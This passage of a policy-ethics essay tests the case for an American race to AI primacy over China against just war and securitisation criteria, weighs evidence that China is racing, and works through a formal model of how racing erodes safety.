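A harmful measure is **necessary** if nothing less harmful would achieve the aim. Whether a measure is necessary therefore depends on the aim chosen, as Walzer shows in his discussion of Hiroshima. American officials argued that the atomic bomb prevented a far bloodier invasion and more fire-bombing. But the United States was itself threatening both, and needed them only because it demanded unconditional surrender, when Walzer thinks it should have settled for less.

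The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Racing may well be necessary for primacy, because no state gets far ahead without trying, but it may not be necessary for survival if keeping pace with the rival would prevent domination. A government that has shown only that primacy requires racing has not shown that it needs to race to survive.

**Proportionality** requires a measure's expected good to outweigh its harm. **Last resort** requires a government to try less harmful options first. Walzer argues that by 1945 the Americans owed the Japanese "an experiment in negotiation" before using the bomb. A government that had never made its AI rival a serious offer would be in a similar position. It might be right to predict that talks would fail, but it could not say that they had failed.

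The last test is a **reasonable chance of success**. Britain mined Norwegian waters in April 1940 to stop shipments of Swedish iron ore to Germany. Germany, which had been tracking the British plans for months, invaded Norway the next day and secured its ore supply for the rest of the war. In an AI race, a state succeeds only if it finishes first and can control what it has built.

### Floyd's test for just securitisation

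The political scientist Rita Floyd has adapted these tests to security policy outside war. Her *Symposium introduction*, which summarises her book *The Morality of Security*, sets out the criteria. She defines securitisation more narrowly than the Copenhagen School does: it must involve measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable, mainly because of the harm they do or risk. A race that knowingly raised the risk of human extinction would surely meet this definition, though a research subsidy would not.

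She gives five criteria for starting.

**Just reason** requires an objective existential threat, one sufficiently likely to destroy the thing threatened or its essential character. A bid for primacy meets this criterion if premises 1 to 4 are true. If the nation would lose only wealth and influence from the rival's victory, the bid fails this criterion and the others do not matter.

**Just referent.** Floyd holds that a political order is worth defending in this way only if it meets its people's basic needs, including autonomy, and it "must respect the human needs of outsiders". A democracy can claim to meet these conditions more easily than a one-party state can, so her theory makes the argument for primacy less equally available to rival states than it would be if any state could plead survival. But Floyd also holds that human beings are always worth defending, so a Chinese official could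 appeal to the safety of the Chinese people even if the Communist Party had no claim to protection. And the more an American government is willing to endanger foreigners, the harder it is for that government to meet the condition about outsiders.

Right intention requires that those who invoke the threat sincerely intend to protect whatever they say is in danger. Many people who warn about China would profit from lighter regulation or tighter trade barriers, but that doesn't make them insincere. Their sincerity would be easier to judge if we knew whether they also support measures that would reduce the danger at their own expense, such as costly security against spies.

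Proportionality requires the expected good to exceed the expected harm, and only the good named in the just reason counts. People often strengthen the case for racing by adding that AI might cure diseases and make everyone richer, but a government that justifies its emergency measures by the threat from China may not count those benefits.

**Chance of success.** Securitisation must be more likely to remove the threat than less harmful alternatives. Floyd stresses, in reply to the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale, that the comparison is relative. A bid for primacy with poor odds could pass if those alternatives had worse odds. This condition is close to premise 5 of the argument for primacy.

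Floyd has no separate criterion of last resort for permissible securitisation. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, a chapter of a later book, she argues that a government may securitise when the evidence suggests it is the best option, but has a duty to do so only if it has tried less harmful options and they have failed. She allows an exception when there is already enough evidence that the alternatives are hopeless, as when missiles are in the air. On her account, then, showing that a bid for primacy is permissible would not establish that a government has a duty to make one, which is what politicians claim when they call winning the race an imperative.

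Three more criteria govern conduct. First, the measures must be appropriate and address only the threat in question. Floyd (2019), in *Just Conduct in Securitization*, rejects measures that exceed the threat or target another issue, so a government could not use the danger from China to exempt AI companies from, for example, consumer law that has no bearing on China. Second, the measures must be effective, aim at the least overall harm, and do less harm to the people they protect than giving up the emergency policy would. This is a serious problem for racing, because loss of control would kill the citizens the race was meant to save. Third, officials must respect certain human rights. Aschenbrenner's plan to monitor AI researchers constantly and limit their freedom to leave would at least need close scrutiny.

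Floyd then requires governments to end the emergency once they have neutralised the threat, ideally to announce that they have done so, and to repair relations enough that the emergency does not return. Primacy fits these requirements badly, because a country that wants to stay far ahead of every rival has to keep working at it, and each rival that begins to catch up looks like a new threat. It is hard to say what event would allow an American president to announce that the emergency was over.

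Floyd acknowledges in her book that perhaps no real case of securitisation meets her standard. The criminologist Ian Loader objects, in the same symposium, that officials in the middle of a panic have no time for moral criteria and may deny that they are securitising anything. Floyd answers that there is usually some time. In Britain, about two weeks passed between the first instruction to stay at home with coronavirus symptoms and a legally binding lockdown. An intelligence explosion might not leave two weeks, but governments have already had several years to think about AI and could settle their criteria in advance.

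Brown (2025), in *The duty to secure and the Just war*, argues that Floyd's reliance on the analytical style of just war theory limits how far her ideas apply. He has a point in this case, because her criteria contain phrases like "sufficiently high probability". Two people who accept all her criteria could still disagree about the numbers, and therefore about AI.

### Domination against extinction

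The following calculation is only an illustration, and all of its probabilities are invented. Suppose that racing cuts the chance of domination by a rival from 30% to 10%, and raises the chance of extinction from 5% to 12%. By the inequality given earlier, with V for the badness of domination and C for that of extinction, racing is the better choice only if

0.20 × V > 0.07 × C,

which means that C must be less than 0.20 / 0.07, or about 2.9, times V. If extinction is twice as bad as domination, the government should race. If it is four times as bad, it should not. Small changes to the inputs move this threshold a long way.

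| What changes | Cut in chance of domination | Rise in chance of extinction | Racing pays only if extinction is less than this many times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting figures) | 20 points | 7 points | 2.9 |
| Racing cuts domination only to 20% | 10 points | 7 points | 1.4 |
| Racing raises extinction only to 7% | 20 points | 2 points | 10 |
| Racing raises extinction to 25% | 20 points | 20 points | 1 |
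| Racing adds a 5-point risk of equally bad tyranny at home | 15 points | 7 points | 2.1 |
| A treaty would cut domination to 15% with no added risk | 5 points | 7 points | 0.7 |

The last row matters most because it compares racing with a treaty, while the other rows compare it with doing nothing. In this example, the treaty leaves a higher chance of domination than racing does (15% against 10%), but it is still the better choice unless domination is worse than extinction. People who defend racing usually compare it with doing nothing, which makes it look much better than it would next to a mediocre alternative.

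The fifth row reflects Rendall and colleagues' response to Aschenbrenner's fear of permanent totalitarian rule. They find the fear reasonable but argue that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator in America.

Nobody knows the true inputs, and even how much racing raises the risk is disputed. Walzer suggests which guesses to use in a later preface, where he looks back at the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He considers the argument that a short war would have taken a smaller toll than containing Saddam Hussein indefinitely. The argument worked only on an optimistic estimate of the war's toll, and he thinks leaders have no moral right to such optimism when other people bear the risk. A government that thinks racing might add anywhere from 2 to 20 percentage points to the chance of extinction should not plan on 2.

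### People outside both countries

The calculation so far leaves open whose lives count. A person in Brazil or Nigeria would die in an extinction caused by an American bid for AI primacy, but has no vote in the United States and may gain little from its victory.

To see how much this matters, let s be how bad domination is for each person who suffers it, as a fraction of how bad death would be. Let w be how much a foreigner counts compared with a citizen. There are about 23 people outside the United States for every American. If the rival's victory would mean domination for Americans only, racing pays when

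0.20 × s > 0.07 × (1 + 23w).

An American leader who gives foreigners no weight (w = 0) should race only if domination is at least 35% as bad as death. If the leader counts a foreigner as a tenth of a citizen, domination has to be more than 1.15 times as bad as death (s > 1.15) to justify racing. A leader can therefore value Americans far more than foreigners and still have reason not to race.

The result changes if the rival would dominate everyone outside its own borders. About 6.8 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people live outside China. Even if all lives count equally, racing then pays as long as domination is at least 42% as bad as death. So a good deal depends on whether an American victory would protect third countries or merely give them a different master. Taiwan and Japan might well gain from it. Countries that would have to accept whichever terms the winner set would gain only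 the difference between the two sets of terms. (These sums leave out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction and might suffer under a lasting tyranny.)

Even when the expected benefits of racing outweigh the harms, people can object to others gambling with their lives. Walzer considers this problem in discussing Britain's mining of Norwegian waters in April 1940. He believed that Britain's cause was just and that its government sincerely thought the mining would help. He still condemned the operation, because Britain was trying to win quickly rather than to avoid disaster, and Norwegians would suffer for it. He argues that a just cause does not transfer the rights of neutral people to the country fighting for it. If a state at war with Hitler could not justifiably use a neutral country to reduce its own risks, it is difficult to see how a state at peace could justifiably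 impose a risk of extinction on every neutral country to improve its position.

A defender of racing might answer that Britain acted against Norway deliberately, while nobody who races intends to harm anyone in Nigeria. Many just war theorists treat harm that is foreseen but not intended as easier to justify than intended harm, but it still needs a justification. Neu goes further in *The supreme emergency of war*, arguing that leaders with moral reasons to act in a way that will foreseeably kill innocent people already face a supreme emergency, whether or not they intend the killing. A 7% risk of death is not certain death, but across eight billion people it amounts to over 500 million expected deaths.

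Governments routinely impose some risks on foreigners, for example by allowing air travel. Most people accept this because the risks are tiny and everyone imposes them on everyone else in return for similar benefits. The risks of a race to superintelligence are neither tiny nor reciprocal. A government can't reasonably be expected to get consent from everyone in the world before doing anything risky, but it could at least consult other countries and share the benefits and safety research with them.

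### Better dead than red

Some Americans in the Cold War said they would be "better dead than red", meaning that nuclear war was preferable to communist rule. Opponents of nuclear weapons reversed the phrase to "better red than dead". Their strongest point was that tyranny, unlike extinction, can end. Hundreds of millions of people lived under communist governments, and many outlived them.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the old reasoning could return and lead officials to accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" of AI because falling behind seems worse. They write that if several countries did this, it would amount to global Russian roulette.

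Walzer doubted that many people had meant the slogan, which he called "not really a believable slogan". He thought nuclear deterrence was popular because it seemed to avoid both outcomes. Each side threatened to retaliate and hoped never to do it. The threat carried a risk of war, but it could work for decades without anyone being killed. A race to superintelligence is different because the danger comes from carrying out the plan. A country that succeeds in building the system then has to find out whether it can control what it has built.

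The people who preferred death also had a serious argument. A country that will accept any terms to avoid war invites other countries to threaten it. Walzer, who disliked the slogan, wrote that new technology should not put "our nation, or any nation, at the mercy of a great power". He concluded that a state facing a nuclear rival would build its own bomb, and that this might be defensible even though threatening to use it was immoral. A supporter of primacy could quote his statement that "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition" against his insistence on imminence. But Walzer was defending a balance in which each side could threaten the other. This supports keeping pace with a rival in AI, or being able to deter it, much better than it supports getting so far ahead that the rival is at one's mercy.

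AI also weakens the assumption that tyranny always ends. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI surveillance might support an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and Aschenbrenner worries about robot police and soldiers. If such a regime lasted as long as humanity did and made most lives miserable, it could be nearly as bad as extinction, or worse. Racing would then be justified on the starting figures above. This is probably the best argument for accepting a large risk, but it requires the rival's rule to be both permanent and terrible. Permanent rule that left most people with decent lives would be a great loss of freedom, but it would not be nearly as bad as extinction.

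It is also not obvious who is entitled to choose. A person can decide to die rather than submit to a tyrant, and others may admire it, but making that choice for a whole population is different. Walzer says leaders might sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law, but "cannot sacrifice their countrymen". He meant this as a reason why leaders may break moral rules to save their people, and defenders of primacy can fairly use it to show that a president may not simply surrender. But it also counts against a president who would stake the lives of those people, most of whom might prefer to live under foreign rule and hope for change.

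### How far special duties and the danger of restraint go

Leaders owe more to their own citizens than to strangers, and an American president who treated Americans and Chinese exactly alike would be failing at the job. Walzer thinks political communities may do things in an emergency that individuals may not do to save themselves, though he admits he cannot fully explain why. But a special duty to some people is a better reason to help them first than to harm others for their sake. Parents may spend their money on their own children while others go hungry, but they may not take food from other children, even when their own would benefit.

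A stronger objection is that restraint can also be reckless. If a careless rival will build superintelligence whatever anyone else does, holding back doesn't keep the chance of extinction at 5%, because the rival may lose control of its system and kill everyone. Racing might then add nothing to the total risk of extinction, or even reduce it if the faster country is more careful. If racing cuts the chance of domination by 20 points without raising the chance of extinction, it is the better choice however bad extinction is. A government that refused to race in order to avoid doing wrong itself would also be risking its citizens' lives. Racing is easiest to defend in this situation, but the defence requires good evidence that the rival will not stop, that it is less careful, and that speeding up will not make one's own side careless as well.

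Without that evidence, a real threat can still justify many measures. Writing about Iraq, Walzer distinguishes war from what he calls force short of war, which he finds much easier to justify against a brutal government with a record of aggression. The containment of Iraq after 1991 included an arms embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones. Parts of this were legally acts of war, but it avoided the unpredictable slaughter of an invasion. Chip controls, spying on a rival's AI projects and protecting one's own laboratories are mostly milder, and a government could defend them on much weaker evidence than it would need for a reckless race. It could also build its own advanced AI at a pace that left time for testing. Only a supreme emergency could justify deliberately killing civilians, if anything could.

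A right to use any means would also be hard for one country to keep for itself. One question in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* is whether an enemy could invoke the idea too. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state that loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority endangers every other state. The racing country would then be threatening the others' survival, and if survival did license any means, they would be allowed to attack its data centres and kill the people inside.

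## How strong the evidence for the threat is

The calculations so far began with an invented 30% chance that a rival would dominate the nation. A figure that high takes a lot to justify. China would have to race, come first, and find that first place gave it the power to dominate. If that is the only route to domination, its probability is

P(China races) × P(China comes first if it races) × P(first place is decisive).

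Suppose China would win such a race 40% of the time. To reach 30% overall, the other two probabilities must multiply to 75%, or about 87% each if they are equal. Anyone who uses the 30% figure must therefore be very confident in both premise 4, that the rival is racing or will race, and premise 2, that coming first would be decisive.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, tested premise 4 in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which became a book chapter in 2026. He examined public rhetoric and public evidence of investment and any effort to concentrate resources. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that none of it supported the view that China was racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted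 by US-associated actors".

Public evidence has limits, because what people in China say, what the government intends and what the country can build can each change without the others. The head of a company can announce that he is pursuing AGI without nearly enough money to build it, and a government that badly wanted superintelligence might say nothing. Spending and policy are better evidence of intent than speeches, because a government in a hurry to build superintelligence has to pay for chips and power.

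Most of the evidence on spending and policy supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, described this evidence in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025). Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and its top leaders had not made AGI a national target. The leaders wanted businesses to adopt AI so that the economy would rely less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI.

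More recent policy documents are similar. In March 2026 China published its 15th Five-Year Plan, which commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That wording shows some interest but hardly suggests a race. It may be even milder in Chinese, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, because the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The article reports no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy. It adds that the government had not moved to centralise computing power, as would be expected in any serious state project to build AGI.

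Some evidence does suggest a race. NBC News reported in October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The travel advice complicates the argument of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who count the movement of researchers between countries as a sign that no race is under way. But a government might give the same advice to protect any valuable industry from spies.

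Chinese and American AI funding is hard to compare. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) cites a caution from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that private investment is not directly comparable with state-backed finance in China, so these figures may understate what Chinese developers have to spend. The Bank of China's trillion yuan could overstate the money going to superintelligence, since it is for AI in general and may also pay for factory robots.

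A Chinese expert at a dialogue in Tokyo reported some Chinese interest in AGI but said that it was not driving Communist Party policy or the decisions of private investors, according to *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists. That is probably a fair summary. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) disagrees, at least in his choice of words, describing two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. He is clearly right if a race just means intense competition in AI, but the argument for primacy depends on the narrower claim that China is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first.

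China may also be holding back because it lacks the means. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American ones, so it would make little sense for them to bet everything on AGI. If that is the main reason, China's restraint could end when chips become plentiful, or when its leaders decide that the United States is close to a decisive advantage. The evidence that China is not racing now is fairly good, but it is much weaker evidence that China will not be racing in 2028.

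Much of this evidence comes from one small group. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the Wire China article, and the Transformer article draws on a paper its author wrote with him. Rendall and colleagues cite him, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Several China specialists whom Transformer interviewed agree with him, but these sources are not all independent. Still, people who believe China is racing have had years to produce evidence of it. When the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an American AGI project in 2024, Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* described the evidence behind the recommendation as "threadbare".

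### Who gains from overstating a rival

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence warrants. It is most likely when a small group knows more about the danger than everyone else and would profit from a strong response. The group's gains are large and immediate, while the costs fall on taxpayers and people in other countries, few of whom can check the claim. Rendall and colleagues think the technology industry's warnings about China resemble past cases of threat inflation, for which they cite the political scientist Jack Snyder. One American case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, a supposed Soviet lead that did not exist.

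An early example in AI dates from 2017, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official eventually concluded that this was only a sales pitch, and eight years later there was still no public sign of the Chinese project.

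Other people who warned about China also stood to gain. Alexandr Wang, then the head of the AI data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which would all benefit if governments took his advice. Transformer reported that the fund was worth over $1.5 billion.

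A threat can be exaggerated without anyone lying. People who build a business around a danger are often the ones who worried about it most to begin with. Officials also have a reason to exaggerate, since voters tend to punish leaders more for missing a threat than for overstating one. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) attributes talk of an AI cold war largely to securitisation by state actors and policy pundits, who treat AI as the key to national security and ideological competition.

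But a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that a claim is false. Bayes' rule makes this precise. After hearing a warning, a listener should revise the odds that China is racing like this:

new odds = old odds × P(warning if China is racing) / P(warning if China is not racing).

Suppose a speaker with something to gain would warn that China is racing 90% of the time, whether or not it was. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the warning should not change a listener's odds that China is racing. If a speaker with nothing to gain would give the same warning 90% of the time when China was racing and 10% of the time when it was not, the warning should multiply those odds by nine. A warning from someone with something to gain can therefore be useless as evidence, but it is not evidence that China is harmless. A listener who learns about Aschenbrenner's fund should go back to whatever the other evidence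 suggested.

People who play down the threat can have interests too. Nvidia would sell more chips if Americans worried less about China, and it has called export controls "misguided". The Chinese expert in Tokyo may have had reasons to play down the country's ambitions. The best protection against both kinds of bias is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any government AGI project put significant intelligence resources into finding out how far China has got, because a false belief in a close race could lead officials to accept a higher risk of catastrophe. Gathering this intelligence would be a good idea even if the hawks turned out to be right.

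### How far behind China is

China's AI capability is easier to observe than its intentions, because its companies publish many of their models. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese developers as doggedly pursuing the American models, sometimes a bit closer and sometimes a bit further behind.

Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese AI by counting the months until a Chinese model matches an American model's score on a set of tests. This figure leaves out models that companies have built but not released. It also depends heavily on the choice of tests, since a developer can train for a popular benchmark and still be well behind on harder work.

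A small gap is also weaker evidence than it seems that China could come first. If Chinese companies stay close partly by distilling American models, as Anthropic claims, their progress depends on those models, and they could stay two months behind for years without being able to lead. The size of the gap is much better evidence of how quickly China can copy existing advances than of how quickly it could make new ones.

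The size of the gap does matter for American hopes of primacy. If it were three months, the United States would have to quadruple its lead to reach even the low end of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants by 2028, while Chinese companies worked to catch up.

People drew opposite conclusions from DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, took it as proof that President Trump had been right to remove his predecessor's AI rules. Several analysts argued for tighter export controls and saw no need for the United States to speed up. Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress before, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, so the panic that followed R1 was not a reliable guide to China's progress.

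### What the chip sales suggest

The American government has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200, a highly capable AI chip, to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see this and other loosening of the chip controls as a sign that Washington has not been racing consistently either. The sales are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the threat, because a government that thought China might soon use superintelligence to end American independence would not let China buy the hardware to train it.

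Officials who favoured selling chips to China seem to have been competing for standing, even while politicians on their own side talked about existential danger. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a stronger reason to make its own. For him, winning meant the world running on American technology. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If AGI is a long way off, selling China a good chip may reduce the United States' commercial or military advantage, but it doesn't threaten the country's survival.

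The Biden administration acted more as if it believed the claim. It imposed broad controls on chip exports in October 2022, and some of its senior members grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT appeared the following month. Axios reporters later wrote that every background conversation with Biden's top officials came back to China.

All this is evidence of what officials believed, and they may have overestimated or underestimated the threat. The H200 decision may also reflect pressure from Nvidia, or disagreements inside the government, more than any considered view of superintelligence. Whatever officials believed, selling Chinese companies more chips makes premise 4 more likely to come true if a shortage of chips is what keeps them from racing.

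### Whether first place would be decisive

The case for a decisive advantage depends mainly on an intelligence explosion, because faster AI progress turns the same lead in time into a much larger lead in capability. Suppose China is three months behind the United States and follows the same path. If AI capability, on some useful measure, doubles every year, the United States is about 19% ahead. Now suppose AI systems take over AI research and the doubling time falls to one month. With the same three-month lead, US systems would be eight times as capable as China's. If capability doubled every two weeks, they would be roughly 64 times as capable.

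By the same calculation, if progress slows again to one doubling a year, China catches up to within 19% three months later. The leader would be far superior only briefly and would need to do something irreversible in that time.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would be enough for one country to dominate another. They suggest that, on a scale of capability levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. They also cite an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that each further improvement takes more data and computing power than the last, which makes it easier to catch up with the frontier than to push it forward. The usual reply is that AI systems could find algorithms that get more out of the same chips, and the improved systems could then find even better algorithms. Nobody knows how many times this could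 happen before the gains began to shrink.

#### Theft and copying

A leader in AI may not be able to keep its models to itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place the AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where only level five can hold off top-priority operations by well-resourced states. Reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months. A spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, gets the finished model without paying for its development. Legal scholars writing for Lawfare call AI knowledge "leaky" in general, and the Lowy Institute commentary points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

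Theft is a serious problem for the leader, but it would not necessarily close the gap. If capability doubles every month, a copy stolen three months ago is one eighth as capable as the leader's current system. The thief also needs the skill to improve it and the chips to run it, and a country with far fewer chips can run far fewer copies. American companies' security might also improve quickly if AI helps defenders more than attackers. Spies would probably have to keep stealing throughout the intelligence explosion to cancel the leader's advantage.

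#### Production

Military strength depends on weapons as well as ideas. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2023) studied earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning those that spread through a whole economy as electricity did. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Ding and Dafoe think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, large numbers of drones and other important weapons matter most, and robotics has advanced too slowly for AI to mass-produce them soon. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence would fill the country with robot factories. That might happen, but people would have to build the first factories, and the leader might have lost its superiority by then.

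If production is decisive, Americans who worry about China may be wrong to focus on who reaches superintelligence first. According to the 2026 AI Index, as summarised in *Who Can Change Course?*, China accounts for a large share of industrial robot installations. The United States could reach superintelligence first and still need longer than China to turn its designs into weapons. China's current policy of putting AI into every industry would then be a more real challenge to American power than a secret AGI project, but a slow one that left Washington time to respond.

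#### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear power can lose its independence only if a rival can escape its retaliation. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argued in a 2025 collection from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find submarines and mobile launchers or to build a leak-proof missile defence. In their account, he also expects even a superintelligence to struggle against these countermeasures.

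The arithmetic supports Fearon. If a country has ten missile submarines at sea and its enemy has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one, the enemy has only a 35% chance of destroying all ten. Even at 99% per submarine, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. A leader who is not reckless would want much better odds before attacking.

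The weak point is the assumption of independence, because a new kind of sensor that could see through seawater would probably find all ten. A superintelligence might also invent something nobody has thought of. Fearon objects that it is hard to specify an invention that, by assumption, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right, but this doesn't show that the danger is probable. Seawater blocks most signals no matter who designs the sensor, and the country under threat could use its own AI, even if it were somewhat behind, to hide its weapons better. A disarming first strike by a country with a large lead is possible, but a government would need far more than this possibility to plan on one or to assume that its rival could carry one out.

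#### What the doubts do to the case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these doubts to revise the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, which only rank the outcomes. Originally, a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They lower the score for both racing from 2 to 1 because a race is dangerous, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

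That goes slightly too far. Racing and restraint now both score 3 against a rival that holds back, but against a rival that races, racing scores 1 and restraint scores 0. Racing therefore never does worse, and a nervous government could still prefer it. But a government no longer gains by racing when its rival holds back, so it has a reason to race only if it expects its rival to race.

An intelligence explosion could change these scores again, because it is the one development that might turn a short lead into domination. A country would also be most likely to lose control of its own systems during an intelligence explosion, since each generation would arrive before anyone had properly tested the previous one.

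## How racing reduces safety

A developer can usually finish sooner by testing less. Whether it does depends on how close its rivals are and how much it minds losing to them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this choice, which researchers who study AI races still build on.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Adding safety lowers the score by the same amount, so a team that is 0.2 behind in capability can make up the difference by reducing its safety by 0.2. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

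A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. Once the leader has picked a safety level s, the second team has two options:

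- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the second team then gets 1 − e, so it expects s(1 − e).
- It can undercut the leader. To win, it must lower its own safety to just below s − D, and it then expects a payoff of about s − D.

The second team lets the leader win as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses

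s = D/e,

or total safety if D is at least as large as e. The paper gives this result without writing out the second team's comparison, but the comparison follows from the payoffs.

With a lead of D = 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The second team then expects a payoff of 0.3 whether it lets the leader win or undercuts it. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team would undercut it, because it would expect 0.40 from undercutting and 0.36 from letting the leader win. If enmity rises to 1 while the technology and both teams' skill stay the same, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without being undercut, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

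The useful result is whether increasing D or e raises or lowers these percentages. They are not forecasts, since nobody can measure real safety on a scale from 0 to 1, and some real precautions slow development more than others.

Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as something people can lower, for example by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Presumably people can raise it too. The paper doesn't discuss securitisation, so what follows is a fairly direct inference from it. A politician who convinces an audience that a rival's victory would end the nation has convinced it that 1 − e is close to zero. Marc Andreessen's claim that Chinese dominance is the greatest single risk of AI implies an enmity of at least 1.

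The effect also depends on whose enmity rises. The paper gives every team the same e, but only the second team's e enters the comparison above. If the United States is ahead, the pressure on American developers to cut safety comes mainly from Chinese fear of an American victory. A speech in Washington about the danger from China may therefore do less to reduce safety than an official promise of "unquestioned and unchallenged" American dominance, which gives Chinese leaders more reason to fear losing.

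High enmity (e) may be accurate, because losing might really be that bad. But even an accurate fear leaves both teams worse off. With D = 0.2, raising enmity from 0.4 to 1 lowers the leader's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.2 and the second team's from 0.3 to 0. An exaggerated fear brings the same extra risk of disaster without any real danger to justify it.

Adding teams usually makes things worse, because the best two are then likely to be closer together. This seems to favour Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal to merge the leading American companies into one government project. But the benefit can disappear if the merger frightens the rival. To average over all possible leads, the paper assumes that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. With n teams that know each other's capabilities, and µ smaller than e, the average chance of disaster is

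1 − µ / (e(n + 1)).

If five companies in two countries become two national projects, n + 1 falls from 6 to 3. If enmity also doubles, say from 0.4 to 0.8, the two changes cancel and the chance of disaster stays the same.

### What the teams know about each other

The most surprising finding in *Racing to the Precipice* is that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams. A large µ means skill matters much more for winning than cutting corners does.

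| Situation | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot (µ = 2), enmity is 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters little (µ = 0.5), enmity is 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams know neither their own position nor their rivals'. A team without this information has to plan for an average race, but one that learns it is weak, or that its rival is right behind it, has a reason to take more risk. Which of the other two cases is worse depends on the enmity between teams and on how much skill matters.

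*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) complicates the earlier Armstrong result, which on its own would be a strong argument against spying on China's AI projects to find out how far they have got. In the later model, states that learn about a rival may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. The first effect tends to be stronger, so public information is safer than private information, except in highly decisive races, where a small lead in performance greatly improves a state's chance of winning. The Armstrong result fits this pattern because the highest score always wins in that model, however small the margin, which makes the race as decisive as possible.

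So the value of intelligence about a rival depends on premise 2 of the case for primacy, that coming first would be decisive. Accurate knowledge of a close race could be dangerous if a small lead would be decisive, but if it wouldn't, governments on both sides are probably safer knowing who is ahead and by how much.

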